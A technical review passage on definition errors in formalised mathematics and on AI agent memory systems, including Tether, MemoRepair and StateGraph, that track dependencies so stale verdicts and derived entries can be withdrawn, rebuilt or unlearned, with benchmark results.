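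Another definition was meant to describe groups that grow no faster than a polynomial. It required a count to be at most *C* · *n*ᵈ for every natural number *n*. Lean's natural numbers include 0, where this bound is 0 for any positive *d*, so the definition excluded groups it should have included.

### How people notice

An unexpectedly easy proof is often a sign of a mistake in the statement being proved. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI provers on the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find such mistakes. For instance, a draft of one question about infinite graphs required certain parts of the graph to need exactly ℵ₀ colors (ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number), and Google's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution. The original paper by Erdős and Hajnal asked for at most ℵ₀ colors, but a later paper by Erdős did not make this clear.

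In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement contained an unintended extra condition. The record of what the proof used helped show that the proof also worked without this condition, but only after a person had spotted the error.

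The maintainers require human review of every contribution, but a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were at least as difficult as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only these last three could easily have led someone to think a proof established more than it did.

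Mathlib's definition of a manifold shows how hard a repair can be. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, as a sphere's surface does. Mathlib's version also allows edges and corners, and its contributors included only the conditions that their theorems needed. Rothgang (2025), in *Fixing the definition of models with corners*, calls the result "wrong, in the sense of being too general". Mathematicians expect a manifold over the complex numbers to also be one over the real numbers, but the definition did not guarantee this. Floris van Doorn, another contributor, noticed that the region inside a Koch snowflake, whose boundary is jagged at every scale, counted as a smooth manifold.

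The theorems already in the library were still correct, because anything true of every manifold in the loose sense is also true of the ordinary ones. A definition that is too broad therefore does little harm to general theorems. It became a problem here when contributors wanted results that need the missing conditions. A definition that is too narrow, like the one of primes above 3, is more dangerous because theorems that use it appear to cover cases that they don't.

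The contributors then disagreed about what to add. One proposal required the flat model spaces to be convex (the straight line between any two points in the space stays inside it). This would help with theorems about distance but exclude some complex manifolds with boundaries. The discussion began in April 2025 and was still going in late June. Lean could check which proofs still worked after a proposed change, but the contributors had to decide which objects the word "manifold" should cover.

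Reviewing a definition also takes longer when it depends on many others. Guu compares two recent formal proofs. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, which a reader can check quickly. The Moonshine theorem relates an algebraic structure to the Monster, an enormous finite group. To confirm that its statement means what it should, a reader has to follow definitions through two collections too large to inspect quickly. Guu calls unreviewed definitions that other people keep building on "semantic debt".

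Tests can catch some errors before this happens. *Formal Conjectures* encourages authors to accompany a new definition with small theorems about how it should behave, and such supporting statements make up 36 percent of the collection. An author who tried to prove that 1 + *x* has only odd coefficients would have found it impossible under the faulty definition. The valve team could similarly record a few sensor readings next to the definition of pressure in its written notes, along with what a portable gauge showed at the same moments, and the first comparison would have exposed the wrong unit.

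## Tether: recording what an agent's stored verdicts rest on

An AI agent's memory has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, which rejects a conclusion with a missing reason. A language model turns each conversation into notes and can easily leave out the reasons for what it records. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang et al., October 2026) studies the case where the notes are verdicts. In its setting, an assistant helps a user publish software and can first run a verification check on each item. Checks are slow or cost money, so the assistant can skip one if its memory shows that the item has already passed.

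In one test history, the user's first message includes a build log stating that the library grouse v2 uses the model aspen v3, which is signed with the key onyx v4. The assistant checks all three, they pass, and the memory records this. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that onyx v4 has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. The assistant finds the old verdict, which was true when it was written, and publishes a library that no longer passes.

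The news of the failure mentioned only the key, and the request mentioned only the library two steps downstream, so a search for one does not bring up the other. Wang and colleagues call this the non-locality of invalidation and show that a reader can't overcome it by reasoning better.

Suppose two stores are identical except that one also records the failure of onyx v4. If a search for grouse v2 returns the same few records from both, and none mentions onyx, the assistant will make the same decision in both cases. But it should hold the library back if the store records the failure and publish it otherwise. To be right in both cases, it has to run the check that the memory was meant to make unnecessary.

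The valve store has the same problem. Someone who looks up whether valve V was ever overpressured will find E, the entry that says it was. A correction to sensor 7's unit doesn't mention the valve, so the reader may see the same text whether or not the store contains the correction.

### Edges at writing, withdrawal at reading

Tether, a system by Wang and colleagues, records which reasons a verdict depends on when the assistant reaches it, because those reasons are usually in the conversation at that point. If one of them fails much later, the assistant can no longer see the verdict, so Tether uses the recorded dependency.

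The memory contains facts, such as "Service heron v2 is signed with key kestrel v1", and check records, each of which gives the verdict for one exact version of an object. A verdict is true, false or null, where null means nothing has been established. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and about ten stored records retrieved by search, then adds, updates or removes records. In the `derived_from` field of each check record, it lists the exact versions the verdict rests on. The model may record a pass only if the verification tool reported one.

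Each time the assistant reads the memory, an ordinary program goes through the whole store:

1. It marks a version as bad if its own verdict is false or null, or if the store mentions a higher version of the same object.
2. It follows the `derived_from` edges back from every passing verdict. If they lead to a bad version, directly or through other verdicts, it shows the assistant null instead of true.

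The assistant doesn't see the edges, only that nothing is settled about grouse v2, so it runs the check. Unlike a system called MemoRepair, Tether does not itself rebuild what it withdraws. In the tests, the pass through the edges took 0.07 milliseconds per request. The edges made up 11 percent of the store, and recording them increased the writing model's token use by 21 percent.

Null plays the same role as *out* in Doyle's system, but Tether recomputes this status at every read instead of saving it, so a verdict returns automatically once everything it rests on passes again. When Wang and colleagues tried saving the nulls, the assistant wrongly published 2.0 percent of the objects downstream of a failure, up from 0.3 percent. In later sessions, the writing model changed 53 of the saved nulls back to true. It also missed more of the failures themselves.

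Tether keeps one list of reasons for each verdict and requires all of them to hold. That suits software, where a version *v* passes only if nothing is wrong with *v* itself and every version it rests on passes:

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) ∧ pass(*u*₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(*u*ₖ).

A single list of reasons wouldn't suit F, the entry saying that V is damaged, because F has three alternative reasons. If its list contained E, D and H, withdrawing A would make Tether withdraw E, F, H and G, even though the crack reported by the inspector is still on record. A reader would find the order to shut the line unsettled and would have to inspect the valve again.

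### The higher-version rule

A new version of an object may fix a serious flaw in the old one or only add a feature. Tether can't distinguish these cases, so it withdraws every verdict that rests on the old version. This rule caused all of the over-retraction in the main tests, where Tether withdrew 9.6 percent of the passing verdicts that were still correct.

Running the check again solves the problem only until the next read. The higher version is still on record then, so Tether withdraws the verdict again and the assistant has to run another check. This repeated checking probably adds more work in practice than in the tests, because real registries often hold several sound versions of the same object and the tests had few. Wang and colleagues leave to future work a rule that a fresh pass could override.

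If the team recorded a new valve's rating in the valve store as version 2 of B, Tether would withdraw E, even though E concerns a date when the old rating applied.

### Testing with distant failures

FALLOUT, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for this problem, generates artificial histories about software, research and manufacturing. The objects in these histories depend on one another in chains, trees and other patterns. A language model plays the user without being told what the experiment tests. It pastes in records that state the dependencies, and at least five sessions later it reports a failure, sometimes in a message about something else. In other histories, the assistant instead discovers the failure through its own check. An agent without memory goes through each history once, so that every memory system works from the same conversations.

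The main dataset has 720 requests to publish 2,903 candidate objects. Of these objects, 1,364 were downstream of a failure and should have been held back. The assistant was instructed to reuse what its memory had established and check only the rest. Flat is Tether's memory without the edges. The flush treats every earlier verdict as unsettled once the store records any failure. Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems for agents.

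| Memory | Downstream objects wrongly published | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Flat | 61.9% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Flush every verdict | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

With Flat, the assistant published 844 of the 1,364 downstream objects, and with Tether it published 4. Flat did worse further from the failure, with the share published rising from 55 percent at one step to 71 percent at three or more.

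The limited window explains much of this, but not all. When the assistant relied on an outdated verdict and nothing about the failed object was in view, it published 645 of 657 objects. When the window contained a record about the failed object, it still published 199 of 318. Even when the writing model and the assistant could both see the whole store, the assistant published 25 percent of the downstream objects. The model often failed to connect the links of the chain when all of them were in view.

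Tether used 2.54 checks per request, 37 percent fewer than the 4.05 needed to check everything. The checks it skipped were on objects that no failure had affected. Nearly two thirds of the objects in the test had failed or rested on something that had, so the savings should be larger where failures are rarer.

The flush needs no edges and was as safe as Tether, but it used 32 percent more checks. Compared with the flush, the edges therefore improve precision but not safety. FALLOUT also favors the flush, because its failures occur late and close together. In a large store where something fails every day, a flush would amount to checking everything.

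Most of the safety seen with A-Mem and Graphiti came from the assistant running the checks instead of relying on memory. In a smaller test where it was instructed to rely on memory, it published 37 percent of the downstream objects with A-Mem and 26 percent with Graphiti. Graphiti can mark an old fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it, but a revoked key doesn't contradict a library's passing verdict.

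Even a correct mark is useless if the search ignores it, and *StaleBench* (2026) reports that Graphiti's default search does. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems and found that all five sometimes returned revoked facts in their search results. They conclude that the missing control is a validity check at retrieval, not provenance. That is reasonable for a fact marked as revoked, but the verdict on grouse v2 has no such mark, and only its provenance connects it to the key.

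### Real security advisories

Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 vulnerability advisories for Go software, using real libraries whose dependency files require a vulnerable version and invented services built on top of them. The writing model recorded 332 of the 334 dependencies between versions. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck of the affected versions, the assistant published 62 percent of the downstream objects with Flat and none with Tether.

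The result was less clear when the user only mentioned an advisory in passing. Each advisory gives a range of version numbers, and the writing model rarely worked out which stored versions fell within it. With either memory, the assistant published about two thirds of the versions that were themselves vulnerable.

Tether still prevented every wrong publication downstream, but only because of the higher-version rule. The store already contained the repaired version of each vulnerable module, so Tether had withdrawn everything that rested on the older versions before the advisory arrived. With the rule switched off, the assistant published 54 percent of the downstream objects. The rule's over-retraction had hidden the model's failure to detect the failures, and it added 0.18 checks per object before any advisory arrived.

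### When the reasons arrive separately

In the main tests, the user stated the dependencies in the same message that asked for the verdicts, and Tether recorded 2,574 of the 2,578 true dependencies. Real conversations are less tidy, so Wang and colleagues built a version of FALLOUT with 20 artificial worlds in which some dependencies arrive in a separate session. The percentages below are again the share of downstream objects that the assistant wrongly published.

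| When the user states the dependencies | Edge recall | Tether | Flat | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the request for verdicts | 1.00 | 0.6% | 57.5% | 1.8% |
| In an earlier session | 0.84 | 9.4% | 58.9% | 2.8% |
| In a later session | 0.66 | 22.1% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The 22.1 percent in the last row is uncertain because it comes from few worlds. It is clearer that missing edges are the cause. Across all three timings, the assistant published only 1 of 370 objects when Tether had every edge in the chain, but 40 of 81 when one was missing.

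When the dependencies came before the verdict, the writing model had to find them again when it recorded the verdict. It wrote all 274 edges whose facts the search had returned and none of the other 52. Small windows therefore cause the same problem for the writer as for the reader. A could be left out of E's justification in the valve store in the same way. The team recorded sensor 7's unit long before the engineer compared the pressures, and a search for the valve's rating might not return that unit.

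If the dependencies came after the verdict was stored, the model had to add them to the existing record. It added 162 of 236 dependency edges when it could see the verdict and none of 21 when it couldn't. Its instructions were to update a record whose standing had changed, but a new dependency doesn't change whether an object passes, so better instructions might recover some of the missing edges. Wang and colleagues suggest storing edges on the records that state the dependencies, so that the model wouldn't need to find the verdict.

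Supplying the true edges reduced wrong publications across this dataset from 9.1 to 0.2 percent, so almost all the errors came from the recording step rather than the retraction step. A-Mem was safer than Tether because the assistant checked nearly everything with A-Mem. When the assistant could check only half the objects, it held back 39 percent of the unaffected ones with A-Mem and 5 percent with Tether. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent that must avoid any wrong publication keep checking everything if its edges are incomplete.

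### Lost edges and weak writers

To measure the effect of edge recall directly, Wang and colleagues deleted edges at random from Tether's nearly complete records. Losing 5, 10 and 20 percent of them led the assistant to publish 5.8, 10.5 and 21.2 percent of the downstream objects. If each edge goes missing with probability *p*, the chance that a chain of *d* edges is broken is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ.

The errors at each distance were close to this figure multiplied by Flat's error rate. With 10 percent of edges missing, 10 percent of one-step chains, 27 percent of three-step chains and 65 percent of ten-step chains are broken. A recall of 90 percent could therefore be adequate for a shallow store but poor for one in which people have built on each other's conclusions for years.

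False edges did less harm. Adding 20 percent more of them doubled the checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30 but did not make the assistant less safe. A team that is unsure whether one entry depends on another should record the edge if it can handle the extra checks.

The quality of the writing model mattered more than any of this. Wang and colleagues repeated the main test with three open-weight models, each serving as both writer and assistant.

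| Model | Flat | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78% | 30% |

The weakest writer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, still recorded 93 percent of the edges. Missing edges accounted for only about half of its 411 downstream errors. In the rest, the model had never recorded the failure, so Tether had nothing to propagate. Qwen missed 22 percent of the failures that users mentioned in passing, compared with 1.7 percent for the model in the main test. For objects that had themselves failed, Qwen did worse with Tether than with Flat, publishing 24 percent of them instead of 9 percent.

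### When the reader can already see the evidence

PACMI, which Wang and colleagues describe as a truth maintenance system for agent memory, starts with edges that human annotators supply. (Yiqi Wang is also the first author of the Tether paper.) Each of its 100 test cases has six memories and one new piece of evidence. The first memory supports the second, which the third uses. For example, a hotel has rooms on a certain date, so an assistant recommends it, and the user plans a trip around it.

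If the hotel then sells out, PACMI marks the first memory as superseded, the second as needing verification and the third as useful only for questions about the past. When it searches its memories to answer a question about the present, it ranks superseded and historical ones lower.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best competing system made 29. But switching off the cascade, the step that follows the edges, raised the errors only from 3 to 11, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). Switching off a separate step that looks for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, raising errors on the 100 questions with such assumptions from 3 to 50.

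The cascade had little chance to help because the model answering the questions could usually work out the consequences of the new evidence itself. It saw five of the store's seven entries, and those five included the new evidence in 98.7 percent of cases. In FALLOUT, by contrast, the model often did not see the news of the failure. The two results are compatible if edges matter mainly in stores too large for a model to see the relevant evidence.

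PACMI's benchmark also barely tests for over-retraction, because in its cases every entry that depends on the bad one should lose its current status. No case resembles F, which depends on A but should stay current after A is withdrawn.

### Dependencies that nobody stated

Tether's writer copies dependencies that the user has spelled out, but many are never stated. In an example from *STALE*, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and no message connects the injury to the commute. The best model in that May 2026 study correctly answered 55.2 percent of questions about such implicit changes.

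In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to infer the missing edges. Their system, StateGraph, first looks for pairs of entries that might be connected, such as entries about the same event or entries linked by the word "because". It then uses a language model to assess whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the second would fail, and weak if the first contributes to the second but the second would survive or become doubtful. Otherwise there is no edge.

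When an entry fails, StateGraph checks for independent support before it withdraws a strict dependent. It marks a weak dependent as uncertain if no other support remains, and does not follow edges beyond it.

In one test case, a parcel was due to go to 12 Elm Street. Someone had printed a label from that address, estimated a Thursday arrival from the label's route, and queued an email announcing the arrival. When the address changed to 88 Oak Avenue, StateGraph withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, but kept an unrelated note about a gift message.

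This case comes from StateChangeBench, a set of 50 author-written cases. StateGraph's first step found only 62.5 percent of the true dependencies, which caps its edge recall. Tether's recall was 99.8 percent when users stated the dependencies alongside the verdicts. Inferring edges is much harder than copying stated ones, and people find it hard too. Human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of each dependency, with a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

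StateGraph still did fairly well at identifying which downstream entries to withdraw. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.5 percent, compared with 64.3 percent for the best existing memory system. Some missed edges did no harm because they led to entries that should have stayed. Others may not have mattered because the model could spot nearby consequences without following edges. With the cascade switched off, StateGraph scored 71.2 percent on entries one step away but only 17.9 percent on entries three or more steps away, compared with 75.1 percent for the full system on those distant entries.

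The check for other support limited over-retraction. StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2 percent of the entries that should have stayed, compared with 25 percent when it withdrew everything it reached. These figures are preliminary. Each depth had only 10 to 15 cases, no significance tests were run, and the record of how many runs were averaged had been lost. The same language model also both proposed the edges and judged them.

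The valve store shows a weakness in StateGraph's rules. Suppose the engineer records the overpressure before the inspector reports the crack. The model then labels the edge from E to F strict, because F has no other support at the time, and later labels the edge from D to F weak, because E already supports F. When the team withdraws A, E fails, and StateGraph correctly keeps F because D still supports it. The "weak" label on D's edge is now wrong, but StateGraph still follows it. When the team also withdraws D, F has no support left, yet StateGraph only marks F as uncertain and stops. H and G remain current, and the line stays shut for a reason that no longer exists.

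### Which edges a repair needs

Edge recall counts every missing dependency equally, but some matter more than others. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* with an assistant that stores conclusions about a supply chain. It receives 24 facts, six of them initially wrong, and combines them using rules such as "at least two of these four conditions hold". A language model records which memories support each conclusion. When a correction arrives, the system follows the edges and recomputes every conclusion they lead to.

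The model recorded 69 percent of the true dependencies, yet following the recorded edges reached 98 to 100 percent of the conclusions that were wrong after a correction. Random sets of edges with the same recall and precision reached only about two thirds of them. A second model recorded 78 percent of the dependencies, which made the system redo more conclusions without finding more errors.

Chae and colleagues explain the difference with what they call a certificate, a set of reasons that is enough to guarantee a conclusion whatever happens to the others. It works much like an environment in de Kleer's labels. For F, the crack D is a certificate by itself. If the writer records only the edge from D, withdrawing A won't lead the system to F, but F doesn't need to be reconsidered because D still guarantees it. Withdrawing D will lead the system to F, which it can then reconsider using all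 the original reasons, including those without a recorded edge. Chae and colleagues prove that this keeps every conclusion correct relative to the current facts, provided that the dependencies don't change, the system derives each conclusion correctly and it can still find all the reasons when it needs them.

E has no such shortcut, because its only certificate is A, B and C together. The objects in FALLOUT are similar, since each one fails if anything it rests on fails. Chae and colleagues also tested a public benchmark of questions that require several lookups in a row, where every step is essential. They found that the edges reached almost the same share of wrong entries as of all dependents. Edge recall is therefore a good measure when a conclusion needs all its reasons, but it is too strict when the conclusion would still hold without some of them.

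Recording the edges can use more tokens than it saves. Chae and colleagues used a separate language model call to identify the reasons for each conclusion. With their main model, this took about 100,000 tokens per test episode and saved at most 2,537 tokens of repair work. Tether avoids the separate call by having the model write the edges while it updates the memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that Tether uses fewer tokens than checking everything once a single check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. That threshold falls toward 1,600 as the assistant handles more requests from the same memory.

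## MemoRepair: withdrawing and rebuilding derived memories

When Tether withdraws a verdict, the assistant can rerun the verification check to get a new one. Other derived entries take more work to replace. An agent may have condensed twenty conversations into a summary, saved the output of a slow tool, or written a procedure that calls five services in order. If one of those conversations contained an error, the summary has to be dropped or rewritten from the remaining conversations.

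Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a system for this step. It assumes that every entry already has a record of the entries it was made from. It starts when someone deletes or corrects an entry, or when a tool changes its interface so that stored procedures no longer work, which the paper calls a migration. MemoRepair then does the following:

1. It withdraws the affected entry and all its dependents, so that no agent can read them.
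2. It picks a way to rebuild each dependent. A program recomputes saved outputs that it can replay, a language model rewrites summaries and procedures, and skills trained into a model's weights go through a process called unlearning. If none of these is possible, the entry is gone for good.
3. It selects the entries that are worth the cost of rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds them in order, using only entries that survived, corrected replacements and dependents it has already rebuilt. It tests each result and republishes those that pass. An entry that fails stays withdrawn, along with everything that needs it.

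Suppose the valve team corrects the unit for sensor 7 in A to millibars. MemoRepair withdraws A, E, F, H and G, the same entries that DRed would remove. With the new unit, the pressure is 52 kilopascals, so the new E records that V was not overpressured. A language model can rewrite F from D, which records the crack the inspector found, and then rewrite H and G. Until it finishes, nobody can read the order to shut the line, although the line still contains a cracked valve. Doyle's module also made the order unreadable, but only while it relabeled the store. With MemoRepair, the order stays unreadable until it is rebuilt, and permanently if the selection step leaves F out. Keeping the old entries readable during the repair would cut the repair time roughly in half, but agents could then keep using the error.

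The loop between F and H can also block rebuilding, because MemoRepair gives each entry a single list of prerequisites, with no alternatives. If F's list includes H, each has to wait for the other, so the system treats both as impossible to rebuild and G stays withdrawn as well. To avoid this, the team has to rebuild F from D alone.

### Choosing what to rebuild

Each entry *i* that MemoRepair might rebuild has a value *w*ᵢ and a cost *c*ᵢ. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the system rebuilds the entry and 0 if it does not. The system maximizes

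Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − λ Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where λ sets how much value a unit of cost must bring. Whenever entry *i* needs entry *j*, the selection must satisfy *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*ⱼ.

Suppose two more entries in the valve store rest on E: T, a timetable for inspecting V, and R, a slide for the monthly report. With invented values and costs, and with λ at 0.3 as in the paper's main tests, their scores are:

| Entry | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
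|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | nothing else on this list | 2 | 10 | −1 |
| T | E | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| R | E | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |

Five selections satisfy the prerequisites. Rebuilding nothing scores 0, E alone −1, E and T 5, E and R −1.5, and all three 4.5, so the best choice is E and T. A program that judged each entry separately would reject E because it scores −1 alone, and then could not rebuild T.

Listing the selections works for three entries, but *n* entries can have up to 2ⁿ selections. Zhao and colleagues avoid the list by turning the problem into a network of pipes. A pipe runs from a source to each entry with a positive score, and from each entry with a negative score to a sink. Each of these pipes has a capacity equal to the absolute value of the entry's score. A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each entry to each of its prerequisites.

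A cut divides the entries into those on the source's side, which the system will rebuild, and those on the sink's side, which it will not. Its size is the total capacity of the pipes leading from the source's side to the sink's side. No finite cut can put T on the source's side and E on the sink's side, because an unlimited pipe connects them. In the example, the cut for E and T has size 1, the cut for all three has size 1.5, and the cut for rebuilding nothing has size 6. A selection's score is the sum of the positive scores, here 6, minus the size of its cut. The smallest cut therefore gives the best selection, and standard algorithms find it efficiently even in large networks.

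This works because λ penalizes cost without capping it. With a fixed budget, the task becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known efficient exact algorithm. The quality of the answer also depends on the values the team assigns. If the team assigned little value to the order to shut the line, the optimal choice could be to leave that order withdrawn.

### How much came back

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two sets of agent histories. ToolBench contains calls to outside tools with their saved outputs and procedures, and MemoryArena contains long series of linked tasks with stored preferences and events. They compared MemoRepair with a system that attempts every possible repair, and set that system's repair effort to 1.

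| Histories | Event | Republished when repairing everything | Republished by MemoRepair | Cost of MemoRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench | migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena | migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

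MemoRepair recovered 91 to 94 percent of what the exhaustive system recovered, at 57 to 76 percent of the cost. But neither system restored most of the withdrawn entries. The percentages exclude entries that MemoRepair marked for removal from the start, so the share of all withdrawn entries that returned was even lower. Deletions in MemoryArena were the hardest case because most of the records and answers there needed the deleted entry as an input.

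Six existing memory systems left 70 to 94 percent of the affected entries readable, and 92 to nearly 100 percent of the agents' later actions used invalidated information. With MemoRepair, both figures were zero. This follows from the setup, because Zhao and colleagues supplied every dependency edge and the system withdraws everything those edges reach. Withdrawing the dependents and rebuilding nothing would also bring both figures to zero, with no repair work. The informative results are therefore the share of entries restored and the work needed to rebuild them.

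When Zhao and colleagues deleted edges at random, the share of affected entries that stayed readable rose quickly. It was 8.6 percent with 0.5 percent of the edges missing, 17.7 percent with 1 percent, 34.2 percent with 2 percent and 61.8 percent with 5 percent. The earlier formula for broken chains gives similar figures if each entry depends on a chain of about 19 edges. Missing edges did far more harm here than in the tests of Tether.

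Checking only the format of a rebuilt entry gave a false-pass rate of 88.6 percent, and checking only its performance on earlier tasks gave 29.8 percent. No faulty entry passed the full set of checks in this experiment, but Zhao and colleagues warn that an entry can pass and still be wrong in a situation the checks don't cover.

### Skills stored in a model's weights

An agent can also acquire a skill through training. One of the skills in the ToolBench tests is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts how a larger language model behaves. If some of its training examples were wrong, nobody can identify and delete the weights that hold the error. The team can withdraw the adapter completely by no longer loading it, but must then replace it.

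The team could train a new adapter on the surviving examples, but unlearning is quicker. It adjusts the existing weights to suppress what the bad examples taught while trying to keep everything else. Unlike MemoRepair's other repairs, unlearning starts from the contaminated entry to produce the new version.

In the tests, retraining suppressed 91.8 percent of the material to be forgotten, and 92.5 percent of the retrained adapters passed validation. MemoRepair's default unlearning method, LUNE, reached 86.4 and 84.9 percent on these measures with less than an eighth of the computation. With unlearning alone, 83.4 percent of later actions still used invalidated information from summaries and procedures that remained readable. Withdrawing those entries without unlearning reduced that figure to zero, but the adapter then suppressed only 12.5 percent of the material.

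These results describe the adapter soon after the repair. Other research from 2026 shows that unlearned material can return, sometimes without anyone trying to recover it.

One cause is quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes each weight by less than the rounding step, so rounding can undo the change. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that, on a test with news articles, unlearned models kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge of the articles at full precision, but about 54 percent after rounding to 4 bits.

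Researchers disagree about how much better methods can do to prevent this. The first of these papers proposes unlearning through an adapter, which should concentrate the change in fewer weights and make it large enough to survive rounding. But Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods with adapters and found none that combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit rounding. A newer method, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), did better. After 4-bit rounding, the model's score for remaining knowledge rose from about 19 to 29 on news articles and fell from about 31 to 25 on books.

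Further training can also bring back unlearned facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of those authors, and then trained it on harmless questions. Training on other facts about the ten, such as their birthplaces, did little to bring back their names. Training on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in…?" brought the names back much more readily, even though the questions were about different authors. Rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it largely prevented this.

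Training on unrelated material can have the same effect. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that such training moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning barely changes the first two thirds of a model's layers, so it may alter the model's output more than its stored knowledge. An agent that keeps training its skills on new tasks could therefore bring back an error long after the repair passed its tests.

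A model may also infer an unlearned fact from related facts it still has. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a minimum cut to choose which of those supporting facts to unlearn too. This suits private information, which should become impossible to reconstruct. It would be the wrong approach for the valve team, which wants to keep F after losing A, since D still supports F.

If the team must be sure an error is gone, it should discard the adapter and train a new one from the surviving examples. This is only possible if the team kept the examples and knows which were bad.

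### Why a rebuild is not like a software build

When a programmer changes a source file, a build tool recompiles the parts of the program that depend on it. Finding the outdated parts is most of the job, because the compiler rebuilds them by fixed rules. A language model doesn't rewrite a summary by fixed rules, so the new summary isn't guaranteed to be correct.

In an example from the MemShift benchmark, an assistant stored a list of a user's active projects, defined as projects with at least one open task. The list was Beacon, Delta Migration and Horizon Audit. The user then changed the definition to projects with a task created or updated in the last 14 days, which left only Horizon Audit. The memory system detected the change and used Qwen3.5-9B to derive the list again. Afterwards, the assistant answered with all three old projects and a fourth, Garnet.

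Xu and colleagues ran this model at temperature 0, where it picks the most likely next word each time, so randomness didn't cause the wrong answer. The result also depends on which model does the rebuilding. On changed items for which the models had every relevant record, Qwen3.5-9B was right 36.8 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 94.4 percent. A team that switches models may therefore get a different store from the same premises. In the main tests of such switches, at least 97 percent of the correct answers stayed correct, and most of those that didn't were values computed from a user's definition.

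A model can instead write one program for each definition, which the memory can run whenever something changes. This restores the repeatability of a software build, but any mistake in the program is repeated too. Qwen's program for identifying important e-mail senders ran without errors but never produced the right list. Returning error messages to the model made more programs run but did not lead to more correct values. After changes to the records, the programs still raised accuracy on the affected definition-based values by 57 percentage points over the model's own rewriting, compared with 83 points for exact recomputation. For simple facts, the programs could do harm because they often returned a value from a deleted record.

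### Entries read and entries relied on

MemoRepair needs an edge from every entry that a conclusion relied on. An agent can easily log everything the writer read, but much of it, such as newsletters that a search happened to return, had no effect on the conclusion. If all of it were recorded as edges, every new newsletter in the same thread would trigger another rebuild.

The model's own citations for a memory give a shorter list of dependencies. In the MemShift tests, watching only the conversations and other record groups that contained those citations missed 16.9 percent of the changed values after records were revised, and 32.4 percent after definitions changed. Nearly all the misses came from records that began or stopped counting toward a value after the model had written it, not from faulty citations.

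For example, suppose a list of important contacts consists of everyone who has attended at least five one-off meetings with the user in the last 90 days. A colleague who has attended four isn't on the list. A fifth meeting next week will add the colleague, but a log of what the writer read today can't include that meeting. When one of the five meetings is more than 90 days old, the colleague will drop off the list, although no record has changed.

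Tracking whole sources avoids most of these misses, because any change to the calendar then marks everything derived from it. This missed at most 0.6 percent of the changed values but marked over 99 percent of the unchanged ones, which amounts to rebuilding the whole store. Tracking the true dependencies would have marked only 4 to 17 percent of the unchanged values. To get close to that, the memory would have to store a description of what each value depends on, such as "all one-off meetings in the last 90 days", instead of a list of entries.

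The valve team would have this problem with an entry such as "no inspection has found damage to V". Doyle's out-lists can make an entry depend on the absence of another, but only if someone names the other entry in advance. MemoRepair responds to deletions, corrections and migrations, so adding D, the report of a crack, would not trigger it.

### Accepting part of a repair

A model that rebuilds several linked entries may get some right and others wrong. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what to keep when this happens. In its experiments, a model proposes new values for the entries in a set of linked projects, and a program checks each value against the entries it depends on.

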